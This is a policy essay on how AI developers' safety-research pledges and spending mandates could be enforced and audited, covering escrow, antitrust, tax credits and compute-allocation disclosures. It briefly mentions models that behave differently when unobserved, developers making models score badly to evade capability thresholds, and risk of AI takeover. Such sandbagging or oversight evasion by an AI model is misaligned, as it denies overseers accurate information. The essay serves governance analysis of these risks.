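A developer that wanted people to believe its pledge could arrange to lose something by breaking it. OpenAI's Charter shows that a statement of principles isn't enough. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted the Charter to include a promise to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and to give that rival OpenAI's resources. According to Tech Brew, Amodei found as Microsoft's 2019 investment closed that the deal let Microsoft veto a merger with such a rival. The promise stayed in the Charter, but OpenAI could no longer keep it without Microsoft's permission.

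Despite its name, OpenAI's Charter is a public statement with little legal force. A company's legal charter is its certificate of incorporation, filed with the state. A developer could use that certificate to reserve a percentage of its compute for safety research and to give an outside body a special share of stock. The company would then need that body's consent to change the rule. If managers diverted the reserved compute, the outside body could ask a court to stop them. The percentage would need to apply to each year's total compute, or the reserved amount would become a smaller part of the total as the company grew.

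Escrow could enforce such a pledge without a lawsuit. For example, a developer that promised $400 million of compute for safety research over four years could deposit $100 million with an independent agent at the start of each year. If its researchers received only $70 million of compute in the first year, the agent would return $70 million to the developer and send the other $30 million to an outside research fund, so the developer would save nothing by refusing the researchers' requests.

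The deposit might have to be larger when chips are scarce. If the developer could earn $60 million by using the withheld chips for a new product, it would forfeit the $30 million deposit and still gain $30 million. A deposit of twice the compute's value would remove that gain. The agent would also need an auditor who could tell safety research from other work.

BP's research promise after the Deepwater Horizon spill had some of these features, with a fixed sum and an independent board. OpenAI promised a share of its compute without publicly measuring the total, and its managers decided every quarter how much to provide.

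But no company has to sign such a contract or change its charter. A company that already plans to fund the research loses little by binding itself, while one that wants to remain free to change its plans will refuse. A government that buys AI services, or an insurer, could give reluctant companies a reason to commit by making a binding pledge a condition of doing business.

### The White House accord

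The newest promises come from a document that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team, and then an independent auditor, should check that this monitoring works. A board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

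The accord does not commit companies to spending anything on research. Better monitoring may require some research, and the auditors will cost money, but a company could do everything in the document without funding a single alignment project. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord's steps into law later. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take robust legal liability, regulation and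 an end to the race between developers.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The dates are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

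These promises are still much easier to check than the 20% pledge, because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by 1 January. If it told customers it had when it hadn't, the FTC could treat the claim as a false statement of fact without having to show what the company had intended months earlier. A research pledge could likewise specify an amount of compute, a date and a named auditor.

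OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Assessors who work on site could in principle also see how much compute the safety researchers use, if OpenAI agreed to add that to their task.

### When rivals promise together

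Competition gives each developer a reason to abandon a pledge that its rivals haven't made. A joint promise would help with this and let developers split the cost of research that none of them would fund alone. A contract between them would be easier to enforce than an announcement, since each company gives the others something in return and any of them could sue a partner that didn't pay.

But competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their loss.

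A group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. Their lawsuit accuses the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The four named subscribers want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

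The companies allegedly made their agreement largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded approvingly the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

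The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, because rivals can share an opinion, and even act alike, without breaking the law. Four executives praising the same idea on the same day suggests an agreement, but it doesn't establish that any of them committed to a particular delay. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself for the sake of safety, but they object to the companies doing it together.

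If there was an agreement, its good purpose might not make it legal. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court rejected this defence because an association can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

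A joint promise to fund safety research carries less legal risk than a joint slowdown. Suppose four developers each have 1,000 units of compute. Agreeing to use no more than 600 each for capability research would directly limit how fast their products improve, while agreeing to use at least 100 each for safety would still let them buy more chips and use them however they like. Subscribers might complain that those 100 units would otherwise have gone into better products, but a court would also have to consider how much the safety research benefited them.

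A 1984 federal law reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. If the companies notify the government beforehand, people who sue can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. The law doesn't protect agreements on prices or output, so the companies would have to keep their research fund separate from any discussion of when to release models.

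Joint research can also hide an agreement to do less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research arrangement to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled. Similarly, if four AI developers each promised 5%, their agreement could protect them from a rival that might otherwise have committed 15% and used its record to win customers. A minimum leaves each company free to do more, and publishing the results makes it harder for the companies to hide that they are all doing little.

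Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before giving the public more confidence. A company doesn't need an exemption for anything it does alone, including setting aside compute for its own researchers, but it may need one for a bargain in which its contribution depends on another company's.

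The White House accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but that doesn't settle the matter. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that companies can't defend an illegal agreement by showing that government officials knew of and approved it. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, but private parties could still sue. Only Congress can provide a full exemption.

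Congress could also remove the need for an agreement by requiring every frontier developer to fund safety research. Companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring, and they are allowed to lobby for the law together. The subscribers suing them don't object to that.

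## What would a law requiring safety-research spending demand?

None of the main AI laws in California, New York, the European Union or China requires developers to spend a set amount on safety research. These laws instead require developers to manage risks and report on them. A legislature that wanted a spending mandate would have little AI law to copy, but governments have tried similar rules in other industries, with mixed results.

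### What current AI laws require

SB 53's main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer's safety plan must cover ten subjects, such as how the company tests for catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Research isn't one of them, so a company can comply by using existing precautions, but it can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore legally spend very little on safety if it was open about it, but might break the law by exaggerating its spending.

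*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York Legislature, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require any research. Most of its duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those companies must also pay for oversight by sharing the running costs of the state office that administers the act.

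The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice, which the Commission calls a voluntary tool for complying with the act, is closer to a spending rule than anything in the American laws. Companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage these risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. But the Code doesn't set an amount, and a company could put all of those resources into testing and security rather than research.

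China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover training data, content and security assessments. Amendments to the country's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to supporting AI research and improving safety oversight, but do not set research budgets for companies. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

### What a mandate could fix

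Proposed mandates differ in which quantity they would fix. The table applies four kinds of rule to a developer with 100 units of compute, of which 50 go to capability research, 5 to safety research and 45 to serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) assumes this split as a starting point.

| Rule | Safety compute required | What the developer still decides |
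|---|---|---|
| One-third of research compute | 18.3 units | What to count as research |
| 25% of all compute | 25 units | Where the extra 20 units come from |
| Capability research limited to 15% of compute | None | Whether any of the 35 freed units go to safety |
| Named studies | Whatever the studies need | Whether to do any other research |

The one-third share comes from Bengio and colleagues, who meant it to cover both safety and the ethical use of AI, including work on bias. A company could therefore meet the target without spending a third of its budget on preventing disasters. The increase would still be large. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. A third of that is about $1.4 billion, more than five times the rough estimate of $250 million for its safety work.

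If the law sets minimum safety spending as a share of the research budget, the minimum depends on what the company classifies as research. A company that classified its largest training runs as product development would shrink its research budget and therefore its safety minimum. It could also comply by cutting capability research. A developer that spends $5 billion on capabilities and $1 billion on safety could bring safety to one-third of the total either by raising safety spending to $2.5 billion or by cutting capability spending to $2 billion. A government worried about the pace of AI development might welcome the cut, but the cut wouldn't fund any new safety research.

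Other proposals set the requirement as a share of compute. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, ties the share to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Developers would have to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models scored 205 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169), and more after that.

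The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. To choose the threshold, ptd compares the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster with the $3–6 billion cost of a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. If danger doubles with every five points on the index, as ptd assumes, an increase of 35 points would turn a $5 billion attack into a $640 billion one. Adding 35 points to GPT-6 Astra's score gives the threshold of 204.

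ptd concedes that this calculation is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is weak for another reason, which is that nuclear companies spend the money on containment buildings and backup systems that engineers already know how to build. It can't tell a legislature how much to spend on looking for precautions that don't exist yet.

Tying the spending requirement to capability thresholds is a better idea than the specific amount required. If capabilities improved quickly, the requirement would rise without a new vote. Bengio and colleagues also favour rules that take effect automatically at capability milestones. But a developer just below a threshold would have a reason to make its model score badly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests keeping some tests private and training models on the tested tasks to reveal hidden abilities.

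The same proposal would require developers to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research and 70% for customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and the government would raise it once the research seemed to be working. Developers would have to publish their results and most of their code, so a company that used the compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Developers could instead donate the compute to outside nonprofits.

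AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company required to publish its safety experiments may keep its newest methods out of them, which makes the results less relevant to its newest models. Someone would also have to check the share of resources each company devotes to safety research, perhaps using the audited compute reports that Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

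A ceiling on capability research would mainly give governments and safety researchers more time before more dangerous models arrive. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think the delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up more lasting rules.

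### What more safety compute might achieve

Gan uses a model to estimate how much a larger safety share would reduce the risk. It covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The model assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan also tests a 25% chance. In the model, a regulator divides the developer's compute to minimise this risk, while limiting how much service customers lose and delaying no level of capability by more than a year.

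In the model, the monthly risk of catastrophe is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the risk of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, *k* is the risk added by each further step in capability, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down leaves more time for *S* to grow, but it also means more months of exposure to *h*.

When 5% of compute goes to safety, knowledge grows fast enough that the risk at any given capability level and speed halves about every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%, so the risk halves about every six months. The table shows the results when all the extra compute comes from customers and capability research continues at full speed.

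| Safety share of compute | Customer services lost during the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | None | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 11.5% | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 11.5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 11.5% | 51% |
| About 31% throughout | 34.5% | 41% |

The schedule that starts with a safety share above a third cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These reductions depend on spending most of the safety compute early. A law that set a constant share at the same cost to customers would cut the risk from 75% only to 58%.

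In Gan's model, spending early works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later risk. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them while models are weaker and compute is scarcer. ptd's proposal conflicts with this because it would reach 25% at 205 points, only five points below the level where ptd expects AI to outperform top experts. That is near the end of the period in Gan's model, when most of the useful safety spending should already have happened.

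The argument for raising the share over time is that more capable AI could do much better safety research. Gan's result can reverse only if a given share of compute produces more than about three times as much safety knowledge at the end of the period as at the start. That seems plausible if AI systems take over most of the research. But relying on systems near the end of the period to solve problems that researchers had neglected earlier would still be risky.

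Lawmakers would have to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tested constant shares under 13 sets of assumptions, including weaker research and knowledge that doesn't carry over fully to later models. In the ten cases where safety work didn't also advance capabilities, the risk under the chosen constant share was within 0.3 percentage points of the risk under the best constant share for that case. This result only compares constant shares with each other. The schedule that starts high still does almost seven points better than a constant share at the same cost.

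When safety work also advances capabilities, progress arrives sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knows this can require more safety compute for the same loss to customers. In Gan's main case, a regulator who chose a constant share without knowing this left the risk up to 5.9 points higher than necessary.

A minimum safety share doesn't determine whether the compute comes from customers or capability research. In the main case, it should come from customers if they could use more than about 63.5% of all compute once capability research has finished, up from 45% at the start. Otherwise capability research should slow down as well. The case for slowing research also gets stronger when research takes more than about 64% of a developer's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying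 customers, although some of that served free users. A legislature persuaded by this argument would set both a minimum for safety and a maximum for capability research.

These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Gan assumed that safety research works, setting its productivity so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan also assumed that a regulator can observe and enforce the shares, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. In one test without this last assumption, the risk under the chosen constant share was over 99%.

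### When the minimum becomes the target

Since 2014 India has required large or profitable companies to spend at least 2% of their average net profit on social causes. A company qualifies if, for example, its yearly profit is at least 50 million rupees. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2018) found in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* that companies that had been spending less than 2% raised their spending, while large companies that had been spending more reduced theirs.

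A safety mandate could do the same. If four developers of equal size gave 2%, 4%, 6% and 12% of their compute to safety, the average would be 6%. If a law then set a 5% minimum and all four moved to it, the average would fall to 5%. The two companies that had given the least would do more safety research, but the total would shrink. This matters for the AI Futures Project's suggestion of starting near 5%, because Anthropic estimates that safety already takes about 6% of its research compute (a smaller share of its total compute).

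A company may spend more than its rivals on safety research partly to show that it is more responsible. Once every company can say it meets the legal standard, the extra spending may earn less credit with customers and recruits. Publishing the share each developer spends on safety research, instead of just whether it complied, would preserve some of that advantage. The law could also forbid developers to fall below their past share, but a company that expected such a law would have a reason to keep its share low until the law took effect.

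Still, a spending minimum helps most at companies that do the least safety research. If one careless developer is the most likely source of a disaster, raising the share it spends on safety research from 2% to 5% may outweigh the research lost elsewhere. That depends on whether a company that resents the requirement does useful research, which can't be judged from the amount it spends.

### Paying more for the same research

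American health insurers have worked under a similar rule since 2011. They must spend at least 80% of premiums, or 85% for large employers' plans, on medical care and on improving its quality, and refund the difference to customers if they fall short. An insurer that collects $100 and spends $75 can refund $5, lower its prices or spend $5 more on care.

The rule was meant to lower premiums, but Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone found in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019) that premiums didn't change. Medical costs at insurers that had been below the minimum rose almost exactly enough to close the gap, by 7% for individual policies and 2% for group policies. An insurer allowed to keep a fixed share of premiums has less reason to negotiate hard with hospitals.

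The study suggests that companies comply with a spending minimum when someone checks the accounts and a shortfall is expensive, but that they may stop looking for good value. Under a 25% compute requirement, a safety team that found a way to run its experiments with half the chips would have to find another use for the rest. Required spending could therefore rise much faster than useful research.

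Companies may meet part of the requirement by relabelling other spending as safety research. China gives a large tax cut to companies whose research spending exceeds a set share of sales, which has been 3% for the largest firms. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) found that reported research rose substantially, with many companies reporting just enough to qualify. They estimated that about 24% of the reported research was relabelled spending, but the policy also increased real research.

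Some American insurers also counted general overheads, such as office space and marketing, as improvements to care. After finding this, the federal agency that enforces their rule banned the practice in 2022.

AI developers would find relabelling easier, because so much of their work makes a model both safer and more useful. Monitoring is one example. OpenAI says its new monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs. If that figure applied to all its compute and monitoring counted as safety research, monitoring alone would meet two-thirds of a 25% requirement. India's law deals with part of this problem by excluding activities in a company's normal course of business. A similar exclusion for AI would have to cover routine product testing but not alignment research, even though both are part of a frontier developer's normal business.

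A mandate would need a penalty that made ignoring it unprofitable. India tightened its rule in 2021 and now requires companies to transfer unspent money to public funds or to an account for unfinished projects. Insurers that spend too little must likewise return the shortfall to their customers. Under a similar rule, a developer that underspent on safety by $100 million could have to pay at least that much to outside researchers. The maximum penalties in New York's RAISE Act, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, would be far too small.

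### Four companies running the same experiment

A mandate raises spending without dividing the work among developers. If four developers each have to spend $500 million, all of them might begin with the same $200 million study of how models hide their intentions, because each wants the answer for its own products. Together they would spend $800 million on findings that one study could mostly have provided, leaving $1.2 billion for other safety research instead of $1.8 billion.

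Some repetition is useful, because a method that detects deception in one company's model may fail in another's, and researchers trust a result more when a rival has reproduced it. But developers should choose which studies to repeat, and they can't do that together if they keep their plans secret. Publishing the results comes too late to prevent wasteful duplication, since each developer has already paid for its experiments.

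A public register of planned studies would show the overlaps earlier, as clinical trial registers do. The law could also let developers meet the requirement through a shared research programme. In the earlier four-developer example, no company would fund the $2 billion programme alone, but sharing it would cost each company $500 million, the amount this mandate already requires it to spend. The law would have to give joint projects full credit, because otherwise a company may prefer private research that mostly helps its own products.

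### Ordering particular studies

A regulator could avoid some duplication by ordering each developer to do a different, specific study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a similar power since 2007. When it approves a drug, it can require the manufacturer to investigate a serious safety risk afterwards. It also records studies that manufacturers agree to do voluntarily.

Companies often don't finish postapproval studies promptly. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, Steven Woloshin and colleagues (2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required of manufacturers or agreed on with them in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, 54% were complete, 25% were delayed or still in progress, and 20% hadn't started.

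Some studies need that long because patients can be hard to recruit and some side effects appear slowly. But a manufacturer already selling a drug has little to gain from a study that might reduce its sales. A similar delay would be much worse for AI, since a study finished five years after a model's release would describe a system its developer had probably long since replaced.

One fix is to require the research before release, while the developer still needs the regulator's permission. Congress took a step in this direction in 2022, when it let the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants some drugs accelerated approval. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to let a developer release a model until it had completed a specified study. Developers in the United States don't generally need permission to release a model, so Congress would have to create a licensing system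 as well as a research requirement. A rule tied to release also wouldn't cover models that a company uses only for its own research, which could be dangerous too.

It is easier to check whether a developer ran specific studies than whether it spent a required share on safety research. An auditor can see whether the developer tested how its model behaves when it appears to be unobserved, and other scientists can judge whether the test was any good. The regulator, however, must know which studies to require. It can order a company to measure a known danger, but not to discover a reliable way of aligning advanced AI by a set date. For open problems like that, a law can require at most a serious attempt, which the regulator would have to judge by counting money, staff or compute.

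### Paying developers to do more

Tax credits, such as the 25% credit that ARI proposes, would make safety research cheaper without making it compulsory. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel has argued for tax incentives to encourage AI safety. A credit leaves developers free to reject projects they think are useless, but a company that sees no danger can ignore it, and taxpayers bear part of the cost.

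American tax law already gives relief for research in general, so developers can claim it for much of their capability work. A safety credit would change the balance between safety and capability research only if it were added to that relief. An ordinary credit is also worth little to a developer without taxable profits, unless the government pays it out in cash.

ARI's credit uses the previous year's spending as its baseline, which avoids subsidizing research that a company has done for years. But this also makes the effective subsidy much smaller than 25%. A developer that permanently raised its safety budget from $250 million to $350 million would receive $25 million in the first year. From the second year, its baseline would be $350 million and the credit would stop. Over ten years, it would spend an extra $1 billion and receive $25 million, a subsidy of 2.5%.

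Rapid growth makes this baseline expensive as well as weak. If a developer's safety budget quadrupled every year along with its compute, three-quarters of each year's spending would be above the previous year's level, and the credit would refund about 19% of the total. The company would receive this money for growth it had already planned. If it spent an extra $100 million in one year, it would gain $25 million in credit, but the higher baseline would reduce the next year's credit by the same amount.

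The first general US research credit, introduced in 1981, used a baseline that rose with a company's recent spending, so spending more in one year could reduce its credit in later years. Congress replaced that baseline in 1989, largely because of this problem. A safety credit could instead reward spending above a fixed share of the developer's research budget. With a 5% baseline, a company that permanently raised its safety spending from 5% to 10% of that budget would receive the credit on the additional spending every year.

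Even a well-designed 25% credit would be too small for much of the research that mainly benefits rivals and the public. A company would need a 50% credit to justify funding a $2 billion programme worth $1 billion to it. Raising the rate that high would also double the reward for relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

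## How could an auditor tell safety research from other work?

A tax credit for safety research has the same weakness as a pledge or a spending mandate. Somebody has to decide what counts as safety research and check how much a developer does. If a law required a developer to give 10% of its compute to safety, the developer could reach that figure by doing more safety research, but it could also relabel other work or leave some of its chips out of the total. OpenAI's 20% pledge left room for both, which is partly why nobody outside the company could show whether it was keeping the pledge.

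Published papers leave out most work on frontier language models, so an auditor can't use them to work out what share of a developer's research is on safety. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online post that tried to estimate this share from public sources, also pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of other scientific research, which makes its safety share look smaller than its rivals'.

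An auditor would therefore have to look inside the company, and chips are a sensible place to start. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Chips are easier to count than ideas, and software can log what runs on them.

### From chip-hours to a published share

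The AI Futures Project has proposed the most detailed check so far, the verified compute allocation disclosure. A developer regularly reports what it used its compute for, and an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland made the general case for these disclosures, and Larsen and Dean then set out the steps. Their method is designed to verify limits on capability research, so it would need some changes to verify a minimum for safety research.

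The developer begins by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the developer also records who owns it, which code and data it uses, which other jobs and AI agents it started, and which AI agent launched it, if one did. These records would let an auditor trace a long chain of automated experiments back to the project that began it.

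When a customer uses a model, the log entry lists the account, the model and the amount of text. It normally includes the conversation too, but some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of what they wrote. An auditor can see how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for.

Next, the developer converts all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as the hours an Nvidia H100 chip would need to do the same work. Without this step, a company could give its safety team old chips and count them as equal to new ones. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 hours on old chips and 100,000 hours on new chips that are three times as fast. If its safety researchers get 20,000 of the old-chip hours, they have 10% of the hours but only 5% of the computing power. The conversion is never exact, because a new chip may be much faster at one kind of work and only slightly faster at another.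 Larsen and Dean propose that developers publish the conversion ratios they used.

The developer then classifies each job and estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example because chips were broken, held in reserve or newly installed. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with these figures:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
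| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers (programs that check for misuse) | 4% |
| Research other than capability research | 4% |
| Serving customers where the results feed back into training | 2% |

Even with an agreed table like this one, a developer could quote several figures for its safety share. The non-capability research is 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute, because the research total excludes compute that serves customers or sits idle. If the safeguard classifiers count as safety research, the figures rise to 8% and 11%. If a law required "10% for safety" without specifying how to calculate it, this developer could comply by choosing the 11% figure.

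Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the shares every two weeks, along with the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The developer would also describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

This sample would be good at detecting widespread mislabelling but much worse at measuring it. If a tenth of the compute in the category belonged elsewhere, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. But if three of the 30 projects were mislabelled, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Readers would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the developer writes.

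### What the auditor has to check

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as reported, and confirming that the company isn't using compute the auditor can't see.

Hidden compute matters for a safety minimum because leaving it out of the reported total makes the safety share look larger. A developer that uses 50,000 of its million chips for safety has a share of 5%. If it left 300,000 of its other chips out of its report, the share would appear to be 7.1%.

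Outside estimates could expose a gap that large. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, including what they rent from cloud companies. An auditor could ask a developer why its own total was far below Epoch AI's. But outside estimates probably can't reveal a missing 3%, and they don't show what the chips were used for.

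Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capability research would give companies a strong reason to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

How useful this would be for a safety minimum depends on whether the 6% margin of error is a share of all compute or of each category. If it's a share of all compute, an auditor could easily confirm that a developer had cut capability research from 64% to 19%, as in Larsen and Dean's plan, but couldn't tell a developer that uses 4% of its compute for safety research from one that uses none. If it's a share of each category, the 4% would be between 3.8% and 4.2%, which is accurate enough for any minimum that legislators are likely to choose.

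Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland reports medium confidence in the broader argument. Larsen and Dean also warn that executives might lie, that staff might hide work from their own leaders, and that a company might drift into classifying work generously without anyone deciding to deceive.

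The legal status of the report would affect how seriously executives take these risks. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires, and later in the company's financial statements or a report that a regulator demands. They expect a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure to order thorough internal checks. The auditor also needs some independence. The White House accord's signatories are hiring their own auditors, and an auditor that a developer can replace has a reason to be lenient.

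### Where capability research ends

Classifying jobs takes more judgment than logging or counting. Larsen and Dean treat a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training more capable models and using AI inside the company to help with any of these. AI systems and people would sort the jobs together. Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

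Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, developed a fuller definition. They wanted a category of work such that restricting it by law would substantially slow AI progress, even after companies adjusted or redescribed their work to escape the restriction. They also wanted reasonable experts to agree on most cases.

The simplest rule that meets these aims is to count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower rule because it leaves companies free to spend the rest of their compute on safety and to serve customers. Serving customers spreads power, as well as information about what the models can do. They exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would consider removing one or both exemptions if experts found them too hard to apply.

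Doubtful work counts as capability research because wrongly exempting a project does more damage than wrongly restricting one. A harmless project that is restricted gets less compute, but if work that speeds up AI is exempted, companies can move more and more compute into the exempt category until the limit has little effect. Jobs that use few chips hardly matter either way, so an auditor can concentrate on the big ones.

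Counting doubtful work as capability research would also stop a developer from meeting a safety minimum with ordinary product improvements. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, of which 5 are clearly for safety, 85 are clearly for capabilities and 10 could be either. Its safety share would be 5% under this rule and 15% if the doubtful work counted as safety research.

But the cautious rule would discourage some useful alignment research. Training models on people's ratings of their answers was partly an alignment project, and it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Under the cautious rule, a developer would get no credit for the next idea of this kind. If the law also capped capability research, the developer would have to give up other profitable work to pursue that idea. Companies might then choose safety projects because they have no commercial use, which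 is a poor way to choose research.

A safety minimum also needs a definition of safety research, because work that doesn't advance capabilities may have nothing to do with safety. The table applies the cautious rule to four invented cases.

| Work | Capability research? | Counts towards a safety-research minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved | No | Yes |
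| Finding a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably | Yes, because it also makes them more useful | No |
| Adapting a finished model to a hospital's booking system | Probably not | No |
| Running a finished misuse filter on customers' requests | No | No |

If the law treated all non-capability research as safety research, the hospital project might count. So an auditor would have to ask both whether each project made models more powerful and what danger it was meant to reduce.

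### Anthropic's measurement of itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published a trial version of such a report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

The estimate that safety took about 6% of research compute comes from this exercise and covers 13 to 20 July. The share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the research that AI systems did, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家.

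Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. It didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities, an exclusion close to Westover and Sheffield's rule. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Larsen and Dean's illustrative developer, at 5.9% of research compute, looks very similar on this basis.

A single week's figures can misrepresent the share of research compute that goes to safety. If safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week and the research total is normally 100, a large training run that doubles the total would cut their share from 6% to 3% without affecting their work. A developer that could choose which week to report could pick one with a favorable share. Reports that cover every week of the year would avoid these problems.

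A larger problem, which Anthropic points out, is that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't show how much effort a company puts into safety. Suppose a developer employs 200 safety researchers and 400 capability researchers at $1 million each, and the safety researchers use $50 million of compute while the capability researchers use $2.95 billion. Safety then accounts for a third of the researchers, 7% of the spending and less than 2% of the compute.

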